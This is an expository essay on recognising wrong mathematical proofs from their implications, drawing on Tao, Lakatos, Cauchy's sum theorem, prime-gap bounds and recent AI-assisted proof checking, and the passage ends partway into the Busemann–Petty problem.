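# Recognising a wrong mathematical proof from its implications

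## Written proofs and the errors in them

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement, the theorem, follows from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. Proofs in research papers run from a paragraph to hundreds of pages, and some are wrong. The obvious way to check a proof is to read it line by line until a line fails, but experts often use a quicker method. They ask what else would be true if the argument were right. If that includes something they know to be false, they conclude that the argument contains a mistake, even though they can't yet say where.

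Fermat's Last Theorem is a simple example. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Suppose no step in a hundred-page proof of the theorem depends on n being greater than 2. The same argument would then also prove that 3² + 4² is not 5², so a reader can tell that the proof is wrong without finding the error.

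Why anyone needs such shortcuts has to do with how mathematicians write proofs, and with how often the written proofs fail.

### What a written proof leaves out

Authors omit steps that they expect a trained reader to supply, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to take in. Phrases like "it follows that" and "it is easy to see that" mark the omissions. The sociologist Greiffenhagen (2024) points out in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* that this works only when author and reader agree on what is easy, and that professionals often don't. He repeats the mathematician Boas's remark that when his colleague Bohnenblust said "obvious" it meant obvious, when Bochner said it, it meant half an hour's work, and when von Neumann said it, it meant three months' work for a genius.

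To check a proof, a reader has to rebuild it, which can take days, weeks or months. Greiffenhagen recounts that when Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, two referees spent a whole summer on it and emailed him questions every day. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that finding a mistake could take as much insight and luck as finding a proof, and that some mistakes would go undiscovered for decades.

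A gap is a place where the proof omits reasoning that the reader cannot readily supply. A reader who is stuck there cannot tell whether it is an error. The missing reasoning may be routine for someone better informed, it may be true but take another thirty pages, or it may not exist because the step is false. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (Brent, 2021) describes two cases that began with a reader stuck in this way. In 1888 Henri Poincaré entered a prize competition with an essay, later the winner, that claimed to prove the stability of the solar system. Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor preparing the essay for print, wrote to him about passages he found hard to understand. In December 1889 Poincaré admitted an error that destroyed the stability result. His corrected version was about twice as long, and while writing it he discovered the phenomenon now known as chaos. In 1993 Nick Katz,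 refereeing Wiles's paper on Fermat's Last Theorem, also found a place where the argument did not go through. By September 1994 Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor were close to giving up. Then Wiles saw how to complete the proof by returning to an approach he had tried three years before.

Brent calls what Katz found a "gap" on one page and an "error" on the next. Both words are reasonable, because for over a year nobody knew which was right. Some cases remain unsettled much longer. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of three numbers with a + b = c. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix studied the argument and concluded that there was no proof. Mochizuki disputed that the step they objected to was a gap. In 2021 Brent said only that the status of the proof was unclear.

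### Formal proofs

A formal proof has no gaps, because it spells out every inference in a language that a computer can check. Lean is currently the most widely used of these languages. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that trust in a Lean proof rests on the kernel, a small core program that must accept the proof before it counts. Because the kernel might have a bug, its developers advise running the same proof through several checkers that different programmers wrote independently.

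The largest test of this arrangement so far concerns the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, where s is a complex number with real part greater than 1, and it extends in a standard way to every other complex number except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesised that every other zero has real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) says in plain words that, if this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

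On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that there was no paper in English. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first day's checks: all 175,187 modules compiled, and two kernels written independently of Lean's own accepted the whole proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement it proves in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement had been in Mathlib, Lean's main library, since the project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes.

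Two days before Alpöge's release, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argued in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem should be believed only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of machine-made proofs wastes the attention this requires. They may be right about attention and understanding, but the Riemann case counts against their view that nobody can know a theorem is true before people have digested its proof.

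Philosophers disagree about how a written proof relates to a formal one. Many hold that a written proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal proof. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) call this the Standard View in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. Critics reply that a written proof can usually be formalised in many different ways, and that its formal version loses ideas and methods that the written one contains. Weatherall and Wolfson agree with the critics about where the value of a proof lies, but they accept that correct written proofs generally seem to be formalisable.

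The words "enough work" cause trouble when judging wrong proofs. Jeremy Avigad, a leading defender of the view, allows that the work may include filling gaps and even correcting errors. But if the theorem is true and the repairs can be of any size, even a hopeless written proof might "become" a formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give the practical version of this warning in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*: a formal proof that the computer accepts may not follow the written argument at all, so it does not show that the argument is correct.

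Most written proofs have no formal version. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, fewer than half came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. A referee who receives a manuscript without Lean code has to decide whether to believe a text with omissions.

### How often published proofs are wrong

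Nobody knows precisely how common errors are in published mathematics. The two most quoted figures are also the weakest. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, which shows that errors were common among notable mathematicians but gives no error rate, because there is no matching count of correct papers. The other figure, 50%, comes from Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had once told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers were flawed. Greiffenhagen reports both figures and suspects the second is exaggerated.

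The best of the older evidence comes from George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, who reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews* and read them closely enough to find mistakes. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through the reviews and counted the papers with mistakes. For years he told audiences that about a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs*, Lamport (2019) corrected this to incorrect proofs *or* theorems, which is a very different claim.

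| Bergman's reviews | Papers | With an error | With an incorrect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 51 | 17 (33%) | 8 (16%) |
| All reviews | 84 | 28 (33%) | 11 (13%) |

In two of the first eight cases the theorem was wrong because its author had relied on another of the faulty papers.

These reviews are all by one man, Bergman, in and around ring theory, and Lamport says that nobody should take the numbers as accurate for all of mathematics, though he sees no reason to expect other fields to differ much. Lamport also had to guess which mistakes were errors and which were slips of the pen, because that depends on what the author believed. He is reassured that he classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, with the same result. This should reassure him less than it does, since he also reports that he put one borderline review on the side that reproduced his old total.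 Even so, the figures are probably a lower bound, because Bergman can't have caught every error.

AI models have made it easier to check many more papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich summarises a study in which he and his colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to check papers on the arXiv, the preprint server. The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for explicit counterexamples, meaning cases that meet a theorem's hypotheses but violate its conclusion. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, about 6% had a major error, one that forces the author to rework a central claim. Another 30% had an error with a simple repair, and 28% had a statement whose intent was clear but which was false as written. Among 137 papers from August and September 2026, the share with major errors fell to 1.5%, but that is only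 two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that authors had begun to run such checks themselves before posting. He adds that a model may be worse at finding errors in text that a model helped to write.

The major and the simply repaired errors together come to 36% for the earlier papers, close to Bergman's third. This agreement is not reliable evidence, because a search for counterexamples can only catch theorems that are false as stated. It misses true theorems with worthless proofs, which Lamport had wrongly counted among his "incorrect theorems".

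Other recent counts are harder to use. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, one of them his own, and he confirmed all five by hand. He had picked the papers by interest, and he doesn't say how many mistakes the AI missed. Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 model to translate about 28,000 papers into Lean and marked 1,109 of them as having a key result disproved, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026). That is about 4%, but DeepMind warns that a mismatch does not mean the paper is wrong, because the mistake may lie in the translation. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026),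 but a day is too short to put a useful upper limit on how many of the others are wrong.

A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that about a third of published papers contain a real mistake, and that perhaps one in twenty to one in seven has a seriously wrong main result. The second estimate matters more to anyone deciding whether to believe a surprising theorem, but it is an average over ordinary papers and may not apply to a claimed solution to a famous problem.

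### When the theorem is true anyway

Mathematicians say "the proof is wrong" both when the theorem is false and when the theorem is true but the argument for it contains an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the error. The theorem is true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using some of Kempe's ideas. Wiles's first manuscript on Fermat's Last Theorem also contained an error, although the theorem is true. In September 2026 Anthropic produced a complete formal proof of the theorem along the lines of the repaired argument, as Buzzard reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026).

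In the other situation, the theorem itself is false. Bernstein keeps a running list with many examples in *Proof errors*, partly to counter the impression that such errors happened only long ago. Jan-Erik Roos published a theorem in algebra in 1961 that many people later used, and Amnon Neeman described a counterexample in 2002. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math gave counterexamples to more than 30 published claims connected with the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Bernstein's list also includes theorems that nobody yet knows to be true or false. Semyon Alesker, retracting a theorem he had published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999, wrote, "We do not know if Theorem A is true".

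If a theorem is false, a critic can ignore the proof and look for a counterexample, but if the theorem is true, the critic has to show that the argument fails. In the 11 years after Kempe's paper, nobody could have refuted it by finding a map that needs five colours, because no such map exists.

One bad step can also make some claims false and leave others only unproved. Brent examined a 2021 preprint by Léo Agélas that claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's statement to a family of related functions. Agélas took his key argument from a 2016 paper by Vassilev-Missana, and that argument relies on a false identity. Both theorems that Brent examined in Vassilev-Missana's paper are therefore false, but Agélas's main claim is only left without a proof.

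It is unclear whether Hans Rademacher's 1940s paper on the Riemann hypothesis claimed to prove or disprove it. A journal had accepted the paper and scheduled it for May 1945, but Rademacher withdrew it after Carl Siegel found a flaw. Greiffenhagen describes it as an apparent disproof, as *Time* magazine did then, but Brent thinks *Time* got it backwards and Rademacher was claiming a proof. The manuscript is not available. Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis, so Rademacher's flawed argument was for a true statement if Brent is right, and for a false one otherwise.

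Readers of a new claim about an unsolved problem don't have that hindsight. The standard example in computer science is P versus NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The best-known problem in NP is satisfiability, which is to decide whether some choice of values makes a formula true, where the formula is built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Checking a proposed choice is quick, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that a polynomial-time method for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. Proving that P and NP differ is therefore equivalent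 to proving that no method solves satisfiability in polynomial time.

Most computer scientists expect that P and NP differ. So a claimed proof that they do probably has a true conclusion, as Kempe's did, but its argument may still be worthless.

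## Two ways to show that a proof is wrong

A critic can challenge a proof by finding an error in one of its steps or by showing that its reasoning would imply something false. In a page of advice on his blog, the mathematician Terence Tao calls the first kind of error local and the second global.

He pictures a proof as a chain that starts from A, which everybody accepts, and ends at the theorem E. A implies B, B implies C, C implies D, and D implies E. A local objection is that a particular link fails, for example that C does not follow from B. Someone can also object globally, by arguing that E is false or would have a false or very implausible consequence, without addressing any of the links.

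A global objection relies on the fact that correct steps never lead from a true statement to a false one. So if A is true and E is false, at least one of the four implications is wrong, but the critic doesn't learn which. She can narrow it down by checking whether C is true. If C is false, there is a mistake between A and C; otherwise there is one between C and E. Repeating this would locate a mistake in a thousand-step proof after about ten checks. This rarely works so well in practice, because the intermediate statements in a research proof are often technical claims about objects the author invented, and nobody has an independent way to tell whether they are true.

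If E is true, as Kempe's theorem is, a global objection has to show that the same argument would prove something false about a different problem, as in the example of 3² + 4² = 5².

Even a local error isn't always in one step. Tao's examples are circular arguments and terms that change their meaning. Suppose an author derives C from B with the help of a lemma (an intermediate result), and forty pages later proves the lemma using C. Each passage is valid given what it assumes, but together they prove neither C nor the lemma. Or suppose that "small" means "less than 1/100" where the author proves B, and "as close to zero as we like" where she uses B to get C. Then A implies B in one sense of the word, and B implies C in the other. A critic who uses one meaning throughout will find a bad step, but which step depends on the meaning she picks. Somebody who checks each inference in turn, without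 keeping track of what the others assumed, can miss both kinds of mistake.

### Lakatos's counterexamples

Lakatos had already used the words "local" and "global" in the 1960s, with slightly different meanings. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is an imagined argument between a teacher and his pupils about Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the formula, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

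The teacher gives a proof that Cauchy published in 1811. Imagine the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face, which lowers the total from 2 to 1, and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. Then remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the total still stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so its total is 1, and the total for the original solid was therefore 2.

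Lakatos calls an example a local counterexample if it refutes one of the proof's lemmas, and a global counterexample if it refutes the theorem itself; an example can be both.

| Example | Does it refute a stated lemma? | Does it refute the theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| A triangle taken from the middle of the flattened cube | Yes: no edge or corner goes with it | No: a cube gives 2 |
| A cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | Yes: the surface won't stretch flat after losing a face | Yes: it gives 4 |
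| A cylinder, counted as 3 faces, 2 edges and no corners | Apparently not | Yes: it gives 1 |

One pupil protests that the cylinder isn't a polyhedron. Another replies that it satisfies every lemma as the class has worded it. If you remove the bottom, the rest will stretch flat. It has no corners and so no diagonals, which means the claim that every diagonal cuts a face in two is true because there is nothing to check. Since the theorem still fails for the cylinder, the proof must use an unstated assumption, for example that every face which isn't a triangle has a diagonal. Lakatos turns this into a rule that rests on the same logic as Tao's chain. Whenever an example refutes the theorem but none of the lemmas, one should look for a hidden lemma that it does refute and add it to the list.

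The two uses differ because Lakatos sorts examples and Tao sorts objections. When Katz told Wiles that he couldn't follow a passage, he was raising a local objection in Tao's sense, but he had no counterexample to any lemma. Lakatos's teacher wouldn't have counted this as criticism, since he tells a pupil that "suspicion is not criticism". Similarly, 3² + 4² = 5² supports a global objection to some proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, but it isn't a global counterexample, because the theorem only concerns powers greater than 2. At most it refutes some lemma that the author worded too generally and that the critic hasn't identified. A critic can use the hollow cube to object globally, by pointing out that it gives 4, or locally, by pointing out that its surface won't lie flat.

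### Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions

A function is continuous if small enough changes in x make only small changes in its value, so its graph has no jumps. An infinite series is convergent if its partial sums, the sums of its first n terms, approach a definite value as n grows. In his 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*, Cauchy stated that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is also continuous.

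Write s(x) for the whole sum, sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms, and rₙ(x) for the remainder, which is everything after that. To prove that s is continuous at x, Cauchy has to show that s(x + h) is close to s(x) when h is small. The difference splits into parts:

s(x + h) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + h) − rₙ(x)

The part in brackets is small when h is small, because a sum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. The two remainders are small when n is large, because the series converges. So the whole difference is small.

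This looks convincing, but the theorem fails for the series

sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …

Every term is continuous, and the series converges for every x. Its sum is (π − x)/2 for 0 < x < 2π. At x = 0 every term is zero, so the sum is too. Just to the right of 0 the sum is close to π/2, and just to the left it is close to −π/2. The sum is therefore discontinuous at 0, so Cauchy's proof contains an error.

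The error in the proof shows up when x = 0 and h = 1/n, so that h shrinks as the number of terms grows.

| Number of terms n | h = 1/n | First n terms at h | Whole sum at h | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.938 | 1.521 | 0.583 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.945 | 1.566 | 0.621 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.946 | 1.570 | 0.624 |

The remainder doesn't shrink, even though n is growing. For any fixed h, enough terms will make the remainder as small as one likes, but the number needed increases without limit as h approaches 0. The more terms one takes, the smaller h has to be to keep the part in brackets small. The proof needs an n large enough for h and an h small enough for n, and here no such pair exists. *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics reference work nLab, shows the mistake by giving separate names to the n and the h in each part of the argument. Each inequality is then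 correct, but they concern different values of n and h, and the last line adds them as if the values were the same. So this is the kind of error Tao describes, which lies in a combination of steps.

Fourier already knew series of this type. In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel wrote that Cauchy's theorem "suffers exceptions", as *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) recounts. His example was the same series with x replaced by π − x, which moves the jump. Abel was writing about the binomial series and needed to know when a sum is continuous. He didn't say which step of Cauchy's proof was wrong, but proved what he needed for power series, whose terms are multiples of 1, x, x², x³ and so on. Lakatos called this response exception-barring, which means restricting a theorem to a domain where it seems safe without asking why the proof failed outside it.

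In *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen*, the Munich mathematician Philipp Seidel restated Cauchy's theorem and proof, and observed that they contradict Dirichlet's result that Fourier series can converge to functions with jumps. He added that a familiar integral whose value jumps also gives an example, so one needn't work through Dirichlet's intricate proofs. He reasoned that since the theorem can't hold in general, its proof must rest on "some hidden assumption", which isn't hard to find once one knows it is there.

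Seidel fixed an allowed error and asked, for each h between 0 and some small bound, how many terms it takes before the remainder stays below that error. If a single number N is enough for all these h, Cauchy's proof works. But each h might need only finitely many terms without any single N being enough for all of them. In Seidel's example, the required number could be the integer part of 1/h for every h other than 0, and some finite number at h = 0, in which case the proof fails. He concluded that a series of continuous functions must converge "arbitrarily slowly" near a jump in its sum.

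The assumption that, for any allowed error, however small, a single N works for the whole interval is now called uniform convergence. Seidel didn't use that name, and he stated his theorem as a property of series that fail the condition. His note is usually dated 1847, although its library record gives 1848 as the year of printing. Viertel (2020), in *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, also dates a similar contribution by George Stokes to 1847. Weierstrass often gets credit for having the modern concept first, in a paper dated 1841, but Viertel doubts that date. The paper appeared only in 1894, after editing, and it uses terms and notation missing from Weierstrass's students' lecture notes until the late 1860s or later. The earliest use that Viertel can verify is in a lecture course of 1861.

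Cauchy returned to the theorem in 1853 and now required that the sum of the terms from the nth up to any later one "always" becomes infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He tested the sine series at x = 1/n, as in the table, and found a remainder of about 0.62. He concluded that the series does not meet his condition and is therefore not a counterexample.

Historians still disagree about whether Cauchy had changed the theorem or only explained it. Judith Grabiner thinks that in 1821 he didn't distinguish ordinary from uniform convergence. Enrico Giusti reads "always" in 1853 as "for every x, with the same n", which is uniform convergence in the modern sense. In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017), Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues object that this replaces Cauchy's infinitely small quantities with a later way of thinking. They take "always"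 to mean that the series must also converge when x is itself infinitely small, such as 1/n for an infinitely large n. Abraham Robinson, who made infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s, showed that a condition of this kind amounts to uniform convergence. He still considered the 1821 theorem wrong as stated, according to *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022). nLab reports that Lakatos later came to think Cauchy had meant convergence for a variable x, which may change along with n, and that on that reading the theorem was true all along.

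Cauchy's 1853 text is good evidence of what he meant then, but much weaker evidence of what he meant in 1821. The 1821 statement lacks the word "always", and Bascelli and colleagues allow that it may refer to ordinary convergence. Cauchy also left Abel's remark unanswered for 27 years, which is odd if he had a simple reply. But if the charitable reading is right, Abel refuted a theorem that Cauchy never meant to state. A global objection depends on what the theorem says, so an author can sometimes escape it by clarifying what a word meant.

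### Speed, repairs and loose evidence

Tao claims that global objections are quicker to find than local ones and more likely to hold after someone tries to repair the proof, and that a critic can find them using non-rigorous methods.

The cases above support the claim about speed. Abel published his exception five years after Cauchy's theorem, and the diagnosis came 21 years later. Simon Lhuilier described the hollow cube within about two years of Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula, but nobody pointed out the proof's hidden assumption until 1869, if Lakatos has the history right. However, Lakatos picked both cases because they fit his account of how mathematics grows, so we can't infer from them what usually happens. He also thought that few mathematicians before the 1840s knew how to work back from a counterexample to the proof, which would explain some of the delay. Some local errors are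 also easy to find. Anyone can see, for example, that a triangle may be removed from the middle of the network in Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula. A global objection is quick only for a critic who already knows a fact that conflicts with the conclusion, as Seidel knew Dirichlet's results. Someone who had never met a Fourier series could only have examined Cauchy's proof.

The teacher's response to that triangle illustrates the claim about repairs most clearly. He changes his proof to remove only boundary triangles. The pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth of the ten triangles also removes two edges but no corner, and leaves two separate pieces. So the teacher retreats again and claims only that some order works. This last version is correct for polyhedra that stretch flat in the required way, but Lakatos traces its first proof to 1941, 130 years after Cauchy. None of this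 cast doubt on the theorem about the cube. But the hollow cube gives 4, so no rewriting of the steps will produce a valid proof that it gives 2.

The author can still change the theorem. Lakatos's teacher turns the lemma that the hollow cube refutes into a condition, so the theorem now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. A pupil answers with a small cube standing on top of a larger one. This solid meets the condition, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 3 instead of 2. The face around the base of the small cube is shaped like a ring, and a single diagonal doesn't cut a ring in two. The teacher therefore adds a second condition that rules out such faces.

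Cauchy's theorem has at least two repairs of this sort. Uniform convergence lets us choose n without knowing h. nLab also gives equicontinuity, which requires one bound on h to keep the change in every partial sum small, so that we can choose h without knowing n. Either condition removes the circular dependence between n and h, and the rest of the proof then works.

A repair like this has to make the bad step valid, not just exclude the known counterexample, because otherwise there may be others. It also has to leave a theorem worth having. One of Lakatos's pupils sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any solid that obeys Euler's formula, which would end the dispute but leave nothing to prove. Uniform convergence is a good repair because mathematicians can often verify it without first knowing whether the sum is continuous. However, it excludes some series for which Cauchy's conclusion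 is true. For example, the partial sums xⁿ(1 − xⁿ), for x from 0 to 1, converge everywhere to 0, which is continuous, but they don't converge uniformly because each of them reaches ¼ somewhere. Seidel had left open whether this could happen.

If the objection is that a lemma has a false consequence, the author may have stated the lemma more broadly than the proof requires, and can restrict it to the cases she uses without weakening the theorem. But if the paper claims to solve a famous problem, adding a hypothesis usually leaves the problem unsolved. Someone who announces a proof that P and NP differ, and then has to add an unproved assumption, has shown only that the assumption implies they differ.

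Tao's last point is that the evidence for a global objection can be informal. A critic who doubts E can use a rough calculation, a numerical experiment or an analogy, whereas one who says that C doesn't follow from B has to be precise, because the author will reply about that exact step. For example, the table of remainders above has only three rows and proves nothing about what happens as n goes to infinity, but anyone who drew it up in 1821 would have had good reason to reread the proof with the relation between n and h in mind.

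The drawback of this freedom is that the critic can't be more confident that the proof is wrong than she is that its conclusion, or something else it would imply, is false. If her evidence is a rough calculation, she also has to weigh it against the proof, since a careful argument by a competent author is some evidence that the conclusion is true and her calculation is wrong.

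## Testing what the theorem says

A critic can often find a global objection without reading the proof, by checking the theorem's consequences. George Pólya described the reasoning in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). Suppose a conjecture A implies B. If B is false, then so is A. If B is true, A becomes more credible, and the gain is larger the less likely B seemed beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a claimed theorem, but there a false consequence also shows that the proof contains an error.

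### Special and limiting cases

A truncated cone, shaped like a bucket, has a circle of radius R at one end, a smaller circle of radius r at the other, and height h. Its sloping side has area π(R + r)√((R − r)² + h²). Suppose somebody derives π(R + r)h instead.

| Test | Correct result | π(R + r)h gives |
|---|---|---|
| Swap R and r | No change | No change |
| Double every length | 4 times the area | 4 times the area |
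| r = R, a cylinder | 2πRh | 2πRh |
| r = 0, a full cone | πR√(R² + h²) | πRh |
| h = 0, a flat ring | π(R² − r²) | 0 |

The wrong formula passes the symmetry test, the scaling test and one of the special cases. The flat ring is the most useful test here, because anyone can work out its area without knowing anything about cones.

Scaling can refute some claims without any calculation. One example is the claim that the volume of every solid is at most some constant C times its surface area. Doubling a solid's dimensions multiplies its volume by 8 but its area by only 4, so after enough doublings the inequality fails, whatever C is.

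Brent used similar tests on the false identity behind Agélas's attempted proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Write P(s) for the sum of 1/pˢ over all primes p. The identity is then

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s)

At s = 2 the left side is 12/π², or about 1.2159, and the right side is about 1.2230. Brent also considered s decreasing towards 1. There ζ(s) grows without limit, so the left side approaches 0, but P(s) also grows without limit, and so does the right side. For a third test he expanded both sides as sums of multiples of 1/nˢ and compared the terms for n = 30. On the left the multiple is −2. The right side has no such term, because it only has terms for numbers with at most two different prime factors, and 30 is 2 × 3 × 5. This test also reveals the mistake, which was to leave out numbers with three or more prime factors.

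A special case also refuted a recent paper on P versus NP. In *SAT requires exhaustive search*, Xu and Zhou (2025) claimed a result even stronger than P ≠ NP, about constraint satisfaction problems. These have n variables, d possible values for each, and constraints that each involve at most k variables. Trying every combination takes dⁿ attempts. According to their main theorem, no method is much better: for every constant c below 1, the problem takes more than d^(cn) steps, even when k = 2. But Allender (2025) pointed out in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* that Ryan Williams had published an algorithm for k = 2 more than twenty years earlier that takes only about d^(0.8n) steps, which contradicts the theorem for c = 0.9.

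Williams's algorithm shows why k = 2 is special. It divides the variables into three equal groups and builds a graph with a dot for each way of assigning values within one group. It joins two dots from different groups if their combined assignments violate no constraint. Since no constraint involves more than two variables, three dots that are all joined to one another, forming a triangle, give a complete solution. Each group has about N = d^(n/3) dots, and fast matrix multiplication finds a triangle in roughly N^2.4 steps, which is d^(0.8n).

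Xu and Zhou replied that this algorithm needs a huge amount of memory and that researchers don't consider such algorithms in this context. Allender answered that their theorem contains no limit on memory, and that Williams's paper has more than 500 citations. He is right about the theorem as published. But Xu and Zhou could add a memory limit, and the weaker theorem would still imply P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time method can only use a polynomial amount of memory. The special case doesn't refute that version. *Comment on "SAT requires exhaustive search"* (Allender and Williams, 2026) makes a local objection that does count against it, which is that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how every possible algorithm must work.

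### Consequences that are too strong

Often no known fact contradicts a theorem, but the theorem implies something that experts would be astonished to learn. If A implies B, then A can't be more probable than B, so the force of the objection depends on how credible B is. It helps to distinguish three grades of implausible consequence:

1. **Known to be false.** The theorem is false, and the proof contains an error.
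2. **Strongly believed to be false.** The theorem is probably false.
3. **Believed to be true, but far beyond current methods.** The theorem may well be true. The reason for suspicion is that many able people have tried to prove much less and failed.

Upper bounds on the gaps between primes give examples of all three. Near a large prime p, the average distance to the next prime is about log p, the natural logarithm of p. Some gaps are much longer, and the question is how much longer they can be.

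| Claimed upper bound on the gap after p | Before November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| C log p | Known to be false | Known to be false |
| C (log p)^1.5 | Strongly believed false | Strongly believed false |
| C √p log p | Believed true, beyond current methods | A theorem |
| C √p | Believed true, beyond current methods | Believed true, but the usual argument from the Riemann hypothesis doesn't give it |

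In each row, C is a constant that doesn't depend on p. Erik Westzynthius refuted the first claim in 1931 by proving that, no matter how large C is, some gaps are longer than C log p.

The case against the second is a heuristic that Harald Cramér published in the 1930s. He treated each number near p as prime with probability 1/log p, independently of the others. The probability that none of the next g numbers is prime is then about e^(−g/log p). There are roughly p places where such a run could start, so the expected number of runs is about p · e^(−g/log p), which falls to 1 when g is (log p)². On this reasoning the longest gaps are about (log p)², and any bound with a smaller power of log p must eventually fail. More careful versions of the model predict a somewhat different constant in front of (log p)². Because primes aren't random, the heuristic is a strong argument but not a proof.

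Cramér showed in 1920 that the third bound, C√p log p, follows from the Riemann hypothesis. Without that assumption, Baker, Harman and Pintz proved a bound of about p^0.525 in 2001, which is weaker for large p. Until last November, a reader had good reason to suspect a short paper that claimed to prove C√p log p without the Riemann hypothesis, even though she would have expected the bound to be true. Then Alpöge released his proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it. The bound is now a theorem, so claiming it is no longer a reason to doubt a paper. Slightly stronger claims still are, such as a bound of C√p, or Legendre's conjecture that there is always a prime between two consecutive squares.

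The first grade changes only if somebody finds a mistake in accepted mathematics, while the third changes whenever methods improve, which can happen suddenly. Anyone who dismissed Alpöge's release because the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach raised a false alarm, which is a global objection to a correct argument.

A claim can also have consequences of more than one grade. Let M(x) be the total score of the whole numbers up to x that have no repeated prime factor, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to saying that M(x) grows no faster than x to the power ½ + ε, for every positive ε. In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes wrote to Charles Hermite that he could prove a stronger bound, a constant times √x. He never published a proof, and nobody found one in his papers after his death. Brent reports that most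 experts think the claim is false. Stieltjes's claim was itself in the second grade, but it implied the Riemann hypothesis, which was in the third until last month. That implication is no longer a reason to doubt him, but the experts' view of the stronger bound still is.

### The Busemann–Petty problem

A theorem can also conflict with another paper. Such a conflict revealed an error in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field.

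In 1956 Herbert Busemann and Clinton Petty considered two convex bodies (solids without dents or holes), K and L, that are symmetric about the same centre. They asked whether K must have the smaller volume if every slice through the centre is smaller in K than in L. In n dimensions, the slices are compared by their (n − 1)-dimensional volumes.

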